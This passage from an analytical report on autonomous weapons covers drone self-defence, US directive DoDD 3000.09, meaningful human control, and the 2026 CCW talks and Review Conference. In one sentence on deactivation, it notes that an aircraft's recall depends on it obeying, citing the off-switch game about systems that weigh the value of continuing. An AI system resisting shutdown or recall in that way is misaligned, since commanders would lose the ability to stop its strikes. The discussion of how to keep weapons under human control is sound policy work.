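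Suppose that flying lower raises the chance of identifying a target correctly from 90% to 98% but adds a 2% risk of losing the aircraft. Over 100 attacks, flying lower would on average prevent eight attacks on the wrong target and lead to the loss of two aircraft. If each aircraft carried two people, four people would be shot down, and an air force could reasonably decide that this precaution was not feasible. If the aircraft were uncrewed and cost $2 million each, preventing eight mistakes would cost $4 million, and the same decision would be much harder to defend.

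The rule is the same for crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but applying it can require the uncrewed aircraft to take more risk. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly argue that a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if another available weapon would cause less civilian harm without giving up military advantage. The same reasoning favours an uncrewed aircraft when it can safely take a closer look than a crew could.

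Owners can object that a drone lost today can't verify targets tomorrow. This is a legitimate consideration if drones are scarce, although an air force that kept them all at high altitude would gain little from having them. A stricter demand on drones might also encourage armies to fire long-range missiles instead, which often can't recheck a target. That would be bad for civilians, but the law also requires commanders to take feasible precautions when choosing a weapon, so they aren't free to avoid the demand this way.

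### A boat approaches an uncrewed vessel

Suppose a small boat with four people on board is 600 metres from an armed uncrewed vessel and heading straight for it at 20 knots. The boat will arrive in about a minute, and nobody on it answers the radio. The people could be fishermen, smugglers, sailors who intend to tow the vessel away, or attackers carrying a bomb.

A crewed ship would have good reason to fire on an approaching boat that ignored warnings. In October 2000, two men brought a small boat alongside the destroyer USS Cole in Aden and detonated explosives that killed 17 American sailors. The same explosion beside an empty vessel might kill only the attackers, so the possibility of a bomb is a much weaker reason for an uncrewed vessel to fire.

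An uncrewed vessel approached by a boat can first turn away, sound an alarm and call for help, and it could erase sensitive data if people climb aboard. None of these steps requires the software to know who is in the boat. A warning may also help show the boat's intentions, since a fishing crew that understands it will probably change course. But a boat that keeps coming isn't necessarily hostile, because its engine controls may have jammed or its crew may not understand the warning.

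If these steps fail, the case for deadly force depends on facts that the boat's course doesn't reveal.

| Situation | What the boat threatens | Case for deadly force |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, vessel carries only cameras | Equipment and data | Very weak |
| Peacetime, vessel carries missiles | Other people, if the captors can use the missiles soon | Arguable, if nothing less would stop the capture |
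| Peacetime, crewed ship close behind | The crew's lives, if the boat carries a bomb | Much the same as for any defence of that crew |
| Armed conflict, enemy sailors in the boat | The vessel and its mission | Strong: they are lawful targets, and self-defence isn't needed |
| Armed conflict, people in the boat may be civilians | Uncertain | None while the doubt remains |

An operator with a video link may be able to tell these situations apart, but a minute leaves little time. If the boarding party jams the link first, nobody can. An owner who wants a person to approve any deadly force must then accept losing the vessel. That loss seems acceptable if the vessel carries only cameras. Leaving missiles unattended is harder to justify, and an owner might reasonably decide to send them out only with a crewed ship nearby.

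### The American exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles

The main American policy on such a vessel is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which also governs lost links. The directive usually requires senior approval, but one exemption covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and attack "materiel targets" to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels.

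An operator-supervised weapon can select and attack targets without further input, but it is designed to let an operator stop the attack before it causes unacceptable damage. It is therefore autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, although Just Security notes that people routinely confuse the terms. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that American policy doesn't require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does.

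The exemption for uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive had a similar exemption, but only for defending installations and platforms with people on them. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that it required senior approval before the Pentagon could put a supervised defensive weapon on an uncrewed vehicle.

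He also noticed an odd difference in the new wording on exemptions from senior review. When a supervised weapon defends people, the exemption covers only local defence against attacks that are urgent or so numerous that they might overwhelm the defenders. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles has no such limit. As written, the directive therefore exempts a wider range of uses for a weapon that protects an empty vessel than for one that protects a crew. It gives no reason for the difference, which may be a drafting oversight.

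The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, a four-legged robot, as long as the robot targeted equipment and not people. Limiting targets to equipment would not always protect people, because Scharre's examples of materiel targets include aircraft and vehicles, which often have people inside. The boat in the example would probably count as a materiel target too, even though an attack on it could kill all four people.

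The exemption only determines who has to approve the weapon; it doesn't authorise the vessel to fire. Developers must still test the weapon and obtain a legal review, and the Pentagon must document why the exemption applies. The people who use it must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. Commanders need specific approval to use it in ways the exemptions don't cover. These checks matter, but they leave outsiders with little to examine. Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent, but granting that request would achieve nothing for a weapon that never goes through senior review.

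The directive has a different starting point from Arkin's, whose robot may not use its weapon unless it has a reason under the laws of war. The directive tells developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but its glossary adds that this doesn't mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still completing the mission. A vessel whose only task is to carry cameras might satisfy both approaches by never firing.

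President Trump's order set a 3 September deadline for the update and requires a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No revised text seems to have appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 wording is probably still in force.

### Türkiye's statement on self-protection

In September 2026, Türkiye raised self-protection at the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, shortly before states were due to adopt a final report. According to an automatic, unofficial UN transcript, its delegate said Türkiye was ready to join a consensus on several understandings. One was that paragraph 36(d) of the text does not rule out autonomous functions within mission limits that a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation".

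Türkiye did not specify in its statement what self-protection includes. Listed beside navigation, the term could mean evading a missile or jamming its guidance, without shooting at anybody. It could also include firing at an attacker. Türkiye added that references to control and human judgment should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. That makes it plausible that self-protection includes firing, but it doesn't establish that Türkiye wants machines to decide when to kill.

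Türkiye makes the Kargu-2 and the Bayraktar TB2, so it has a commercial and military interest in a permissive text. Its delegate also opposed using the talks as a basis for a binding treaty and asked that the report not affect legitimate industrial work. The chair agreed to record the statement but did not endorse its interpretation. The statement is therefore good evidence of how Türkiye reads the paragraph, but not of what other states accepted.

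Even on the broader reading, prior authorisation doesn't settle the hardest question, which is when the machine may fire. A commander could authorise a vessel to fire at any boat within 200 metres, or only at boats that have fired first. A person would have authorised either rule in advance, but fishermen would be much safer under the second.

### How states respond to the loss of a drone

The best-known case suggests that losing a drone often doesn't start a war, which weakens one reason for letting drones defend themselves. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4, a large unarmed surveillance drone worth more than $100 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran claimed that the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump prepared strikes on three Iranian sites and then called them off. He said that the estimated 150 deaths would not have been proportionate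 to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

An Iranian commander also claimed that his forces had chosen not to shoot down a nearby American aircraft with 35 people on board. The claim is self-serving and hard to check, but if it is true, both governments treated the absence of a crew as important. Trump had other reasons to avoid a war, so this one case can't show how much the absence of a crew affected his decision. American restraint was also limited, since the United States reportedly responded with a cyberattack.

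Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the idea more directly in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). National-security professionals played through crises that differed only in whether the aircraft involved had a crew. Players who lost a drone tended to respond with more restraint than players who lost a crewed aircraft. This design is better than a single historical case because it changes only one factor. But wargames involve few groups, and the players don't face an angry public or a real enemy.

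Restraint after a loss may also make losses more common, because an opponent who expects a mild response has less reason to hold back. Suppose an opponent shoots down two crewed aircraft in 100 encounters and the owner retaliates 80% of the time, for an average of 1.6 retaliations. If the opponent instead shoots down ten drones in 100 encounters and the owner retaliates 20% of the time, the average is two. Drones could therefore make each incident less likely to escalate while slightly increasing the number that do.

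A drone that shoots back could lose much of the benefit of having no crew. Iran's downing of the RQ-4 killed nobody, which gave Trump a reason to call off the strikes. If an armed drone had fired at the missile crew and killed several of them, Iran's leaders would have had to respond to those deaths. Destroying the incoming missile would be much less likely to kill anyone. An owner who wants a drone to defend itself without starting a larger fight could therefore limit it to destroying weapons already in flight, and let a commander decide whether to attack the people who launched them.

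## Meaningful human control over persistent and one-way weapons

Rules about when a drone may fire assume that people can control it. Meaningful human control is the demand that people have enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for each use of force. States and researchers disagree about how much is enough. A one-way munition stops operating when it strikes, but nobody can undo the strike. A reusable aircraft may still be flying long after the situation its operator judged has changed, although the operator can recall it.

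### Rival accounts of control

Article 36, a British disarmament group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group objected that this promise meant little until the government explained what such control involved. Article 36 wanted meaningful control over every individual attack. In a memorandum to diplomats that November, it said that an operator needs adequate information about the target and its surroundings, that a person must take a positive action to start the attack, and that those who decide must answer for the outcome.

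The word "meaningful" rules out control that exists in name only, where a person starts each attack but adds no judgment to it. In a 2016 briefing for Article 36, Roff and Moyes described a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding why.

Horowitz and Scharre gave a more permissive account in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). On their view, operators must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful. The weapon must also be well tested and its operators well trained, but nobody necessarily has to watch the weapon after launch. They worried that a stricter standard would rule out weapons that armies have used for decades with little objection on these grounds.

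The roboticist Noel Sharkey ranks weapons by how much a person is involved, from choosing every target to having no role. He rejects even a system that picks a target and gives a person a short time to veto it, because people in a hurry tend to accept what a computer suggests.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. The "tracking" condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. The "tracing" condition requires at least one of those people to understand what the system can do and recognise their own responsibility for it.

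These accounts differ on whether a Harpy that circles for nine hours is acceptable. Horowitz and Scharre could accept it if its crew had good reason to think that only military radars would transmit in the area during that time. Sharkey would reject it because nobody chooses or approves the target. It could meet the tracing condition if a well-trained commander ordered the launch, since that commander could be held responsible. But it would probably fail the tracking condition, because its receiver detects only radar signals. If an ambulance stopped beside the radar, the Harpy would still dive, and nobody could prevent the deaths.

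### The ICRC and the CCW's wording

In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic, unofficial transcript, the delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, so they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The delegate agrees with several states that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

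One-way weapons can therefore be under meaningful human control. A Shahed has no operator after launch, but the people who launch it may have adequate control over its effects if its guidance is accurate and its target is an isolated fuel depot. They don't if jamming could push it kilometres off course into a town.

The ICRC also wants limits that go beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a machine may fail to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

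Parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) later took over the work. From 2024 the group negotiated over a draft called the rolling text, which its Dutch chair repeatedly revised. The group's *Rolling text*, dated 18 December 2025, covers lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It says these systems need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that their use and effects comply with international law.

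"Context-appropriate" allows the amount and kind of control to vary. Canada told the group that control could be direct or indirect, and that people could exercise it before or during an attack. This flexibility makes sense for weapons as different as a ship's missile defence and a patrol drone, but it makes it hard to show that any particular state has too little control. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that delegations at the GGE's September 2025 session were still debating what the phrase meant.

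States also disagreed about the word order. Israel objected that "human judgement and control", read as a single concept, suggests that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. It preferred "control and human judgment", and Britain supported that change. Earlier that day, Portugal had argued that control must itself be human. A Harpy with no data link would not meet a requirement for continuous human control, because no one can control it after launch. It might meet a requirement for human judgment before launch if its programmed limits counted as control.

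### The case for existing law

Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules, arguing mainly that existing law is enough. The law of war already bans indiscriminate attacks and requires precautions to protect civilians, whether or not a weapon is autonomous. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting in September 2026 at which Russia found no convincing argument for further restrictions. Russia said autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce the harm of war. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control.

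The American objections were more technical. In another United Nations transcript of the GGE's final session, the United States opposed a draft ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. It could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but argued that existing prohibitions already cover such weapons. It also objected to the phrase "attack by LAWS", arguing that people use weapons to attack, while a weapon is not a person and has no object of attack.

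Vague new terms could also cause trouble. Russia complained that it was unclear what "predictability", "traceability" and "explainability" mean in practice, and offered to help define them. Pakistan answered that each concept has a purpose. A commander can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if its behaviour is predictable, and that judgment is useful only if the weapon reliably behaves as predicted. Investigators can establish who was responsible afterwards only if they can trace and explain what the weapon did. Pakistan has the better argument, because Russia's complaint is a reason to define the terms rather than delete them.

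Singapore made the best practical objection to continuous control, which is that incoming missiles may leave an air-defence crew only seconds, too few for a person to intervene usefully. But this objection applies to weapons that must respond almost immediately, and an operator with a working link to a loitering munition often has several minutes or hours.

Existing law also leaves open questions that a specific rule could answer, such as how long a munition may search before somebody has to reassess the area. In 1996, states set time limits for scattered mines even though they already had general rules against indiscriminate attacks. The United States itself pointed out that some rules of war apply only to particular weapons, including mines. Whether rivals would obey such rules is a harder question for a military power, because limiting only its own weapons could put it at a disadvantage.

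### The proposed measures applied to both designs

Paragraph 7 in section III of the December 2025 rolling text lists measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgment and control. The group had agreed on them only provisionally. One measure is that LAWS should operate under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations. That measure applies in much the same way to one-way and reusable weapons, but the others affect them differently.

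The text would limit the kinds of target a weapon may attack to "military objects". The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use. An operator who correctly identifies the bus as a target at noon may be wrong by one o'clock, while a tank will still be a tank nine hours later. If an operator can't update a munition after launch, it is safer to give it only targets whose status is unlikely to change. This matters less for a reusable aircraft with a good video link, because its operator can look at the bus again. But limiting target types does not protect people standing beside a tank, whichever weapon attacks it.

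A one-way munition can stay in the air only until its fuel runs out, but a reusable aircraft can refuel and take off again. If a commander orders a patrol over a valley and limits each flight to 24 hours, three aircraft taking turns could keep attacking under the same order for a month without exceeding that limit. The time limit for reusable aircraft should therefore run from when a person last assessed the valley, not from take-off.

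A limit on where a weapon may operate can conflict with self-preservation. There is little reason for a one-way munition to leave its permitted area if it would lose a target by doing so, but a reusable aircraft may have to leave to evade a missile. Its designers could let it fly outside the area but prevent it from attacking there. Otherwise, after evading a missile, it could attack in a place that nobody had checked for civilians.

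A munition with one warhead is limited to one engagement, but a crew may launch 50 under one order. If their software mistakes a type of civilian truck for a missile launcher, all 50 may attack such trucks before anyone notices. A limit on each munition would not prevent this, so the commander would need to limit the number of engagements across the whole launch.

A reusable aircraft with four missiles can make the same mistake four times, and more once its crew reloads it. But it can also film the result of the first strike. If each authorisation covers only one engagement, the aircraft has to wait while somebody reviews the film and decides whether to authorise another. A one-way munition destroys its own camera, so its operator needs another aircraft to see what it hit.

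**Changes to the mission.** Under the rolling text, a system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. What counts as a change is sometimes unclear. Under the earlier cost formula, a recoverable munition low on fuel could attack a truck that it had ignored an hour before. An engineer could argue that nothing had changed because a person approved the formula, but an operator who thought she had authorised attacks only on valuable targets would reasonably disagree. Setting a fixed minimum target value avoids this problem.

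For a reusable aircraft, the more important changes may happen on the ground, where engineers can use recordings from one flight to retrain the software for the next. This may satisfy the measure because people are involved, but the retrained aircraft could choose targets differently from the version its commander approved. Another part of the rolling text addresses this with a provision for states to review modifications that significantly affect how an existing weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

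**Deactivation.** Under the text, people should be able to deactivate LAWS in time "and/or" the weapons should contain a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The "and/or" means that a munition without a data link could comply by destroying itself when its search ends, even if nobody could stop it before then. The measure would limit how long the munition stays dangerous but would not guarantee that anyone could prevent a particular strike.

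Even with a working link, an operator has little time to abort a strike during the final dive. A munition diving from 1,000 metres at 50 metres per second takes 20 seconds to hit. If the operator needs five seconds to notice a child and decide to abort, and the order takes another three to have effect, she can prevent the strike only if the child is visible to her within the first 12 seconds.

A reusable aircraft is easier to call back than a one-way weapon, but the missile it fires may not be. Recalling the aircraft after it fires prevents its next attack but doesn't protect the people near the missile's target. Recall also depends on the aircraft obeying, which the off-switch game showed can't be taken for granted in a system that calculates the value of continuing.

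### Long waits and old judgments

A one-way munition can act on an older human judgment than a reusable aircraft does. Suppose planners find no civilians near the likely targets, and each hour brings a 5% chance that some arrive and stay. The chance that civilians are present is about 1.7% after 20 minutes, 37% after nine hours (the endurance of a Harpy NG), and 75% after 27 hours (the endurance of a Bayraktar TB2).

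A TB2 that attacks 20 minutes after take-off therefore relies on a much more recent judgment than a Harpy NG in its ninth hour. Drones that land beside a road and wait for traffic can make the delay between judgment and attack even longer, because they use little power on the ground. A data link can help in either case. If an operator gets a clear view of the target area through a camera, the delay effectively restarts from that moment.

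News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. With a loitering munition, this uncertainty arises because the weapon searches for its target after launch, which is also what makes it useful. A commander who already knew the target's exact location could often use an ordinary missile.

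Bode and Watts studied this problem in their 2023 report on loitering munitions, which catalogued 24 models from public sources and examined the use of such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They found that it was often unclear what role people played in particular attacks. They were also concerned about attacks on people and in towns, where it is harder to tell from sensor data who or what is at the target.

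Bode and Watts's recommendations resemble the rolling text's measures in several ways. They wanted states to keep a person directly assessing each targeting decision in real time, limit how long and where loitering munitions may operate, and keep machine learning out of the munitions' targeting functions. The first recommendation goes further than the rolling text because it would rule out the Harpy, which attacks without a person assessing its target.

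The catalogue is better evidence of what manufacturers offer than of what soldiers do. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate autonomy to buyers and to stress human control when critics ask about it. Strike videos rarely show whether a person or the weapon selected the target. The study is therefore stronger support for concern about unclear human roles than for any estimate of how often loitering munitions choose their own targets.

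The Kargu-2 case in Libya shows how little public evidence there can be. In 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported on the attacks, which took place in March 2020 during fighting between forces allied with the government in Tripoli and those of Khalifa Haftar.

The panel's sentence about the attacks mentions both uncrewed combat aircraft and autonomous weapons, so it doesn't show which carried out any particular strike. It also doesn't confirm that a Kargu-2 killed anyone while operating autonomously. News reports of the first autonomous killing went further than the evidence.

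The chief executive of STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2, said in 2021 that the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pressed a button. STM has an obvious interest in saying this, and its own advertising had promoted the drone's machine-learning software. The statement also doesn't specify when the operator presses the button. An operator who presses it after seeing the target chooses the attack, but one who presses it at launch may know no more about the eventual target than a Harpy's crew does.

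The Kargu-2 flies for only about half an hour, so a person's judgment about a target is less likely to be out of date when it strikes than with a Harpy. The dispute over the Kargu-2 is whether a person had judged the target at all.

### What the September 2026 report kept

The GGE adopted its final report early on 5 September 2026, though officially on the 4th, after the chair proposed stopping the clock. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, reported that 128 countries had agreed to it. American and Russian opposition had put any agreement in doubt on the final day, according to Le Poidevin's Reuters story, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026).

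Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) gives the clearest account of the changes, though the organisation campaigns for a treaty. According to Human Rights Watch, the report still describes what LAWS are, requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that can't comply with the law. But it no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of weapons, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only international humanitarian law (the law of war), whereas earlier drafts covered all international law.

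The chair later described the adopted requirement as "control and human judgment", the word order that Israel and Britain had preferred. Its supporting measures changed during 2026, and the public record is incomplete for some of them.

| Measure in December 2025 | What happened to it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chain of command and human legal assessment | The requirement for human judgment survived; the reference to ethics did not |
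| Limits on target types, duration and area | Limits on time and area were still in the draft debated in September; the ICRC wanted a stricter limit on targets |
| Limit on the number of engagements | In the July draft, but missing from the chair's later proposal; the ICRC and several states asked for it back |
| No significant change of mission by the system | In the draft of 3 September, and very probably in the final report |
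| Deactivation or self-destruction | Deactivation was in the July draft; its final wording is unclear |
| Defined perimeter and military objects only | No longer a separate measure by July |

The evidence for the measure on mission changes is indirect but fairly strong. In a third United Nations transcript, the chair explains the 3 September draft and mentions only small changes to the paragraph that seems to contain the measure, including the word "material" to describe how large a change must be. Türkiye's statement the next evening about self-protection and paragraph 36(d) makes most sense if that paragraph limits changes to the mission parameters a person has authorised.

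The evidence on deactivation is weaker. In a statement delivered on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to keep the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" a weapon. It did not list this among the losses a few days later, so the measure probably survived in some form. This does not show whether self-destruction remained an alternative, which would matter most for a munition that nobody can contact.

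Losing the reference to predictability is worse for weapons that wait a long time. A commander can estimate what a munition will do in the next minute even if its software behaves oddly in rare situations, because it is unlikely to encounter one in that time. Over nine hours it will encounter many more of them. The final report still requires human judgment, but it is harder to see what that judgment could be based on if the weapon's behaviour is not predictable.

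Before the report was adopted, the chair also explained that the text's definition of a LAWS depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended as its main function, according to the United Nations transcript of that evening. On this reading, a Harop with an autonomous mode would count as a LAWS even if its users normally choose the targets themselves. The chair distinguished between a group of targets that people have picked, such as a particular formation, and a category within which the system chooses. A Harpy searching for any radar of a certain type would be covered, while a Switchblade 600 that finished an attack on a vehicle its operator had selected probably would not. The definition does not depend on whether the aircraft comes back.

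States disagreed about how much the measures bind them. The ICRC called them a minimum that every autonomous weapon should meet, with details depending on the case. Canada did not consider them existing obligations or think states had to apply all of them together. Türkiye said the report created no new legal obligations. The GGE recommended only that the Review Conference in November endorse the text and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

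### The Review Conference of November 2026

At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on LAWS but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. According to A News, a group of governmental experts will draft the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol to the CCW.

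Human Rights Watch reported that by September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. A proposal with a 2028 deadline had wider support. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority isn't enough.

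Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the final night. Supporters of a treaty first proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", then a protocol, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. Around 2 a.m., the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold favours a treaty, but other accounts agree on the main change. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that after objections to "negotiate", delegations replaced it with "develop".

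Russia was the most open opponent on the last night. Its chief delegate reportedly told others that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text earlier in the week, and RTS reported that both countries opposed a binding agreement. Campaigners blamed both as well, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which relays Associated Press reporting.

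The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating one. It again called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest.

Article 36 had anticipated such a result. After 42 states declared in September 2025 that the draft was ready for negotiation, its *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* warned that Russia, the United States or others might veto the move or insist on something other than a legal instrument. Russia and the United States can do so again in the new talks, which also work by consensus.

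States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for cluster munitions. They would have wide support, since 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October 2026. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States, Russia, Israel and Türkiye, which make LUCAS, the V2U, the Harpy and the Kargu-2 respectively, all stayed out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions.
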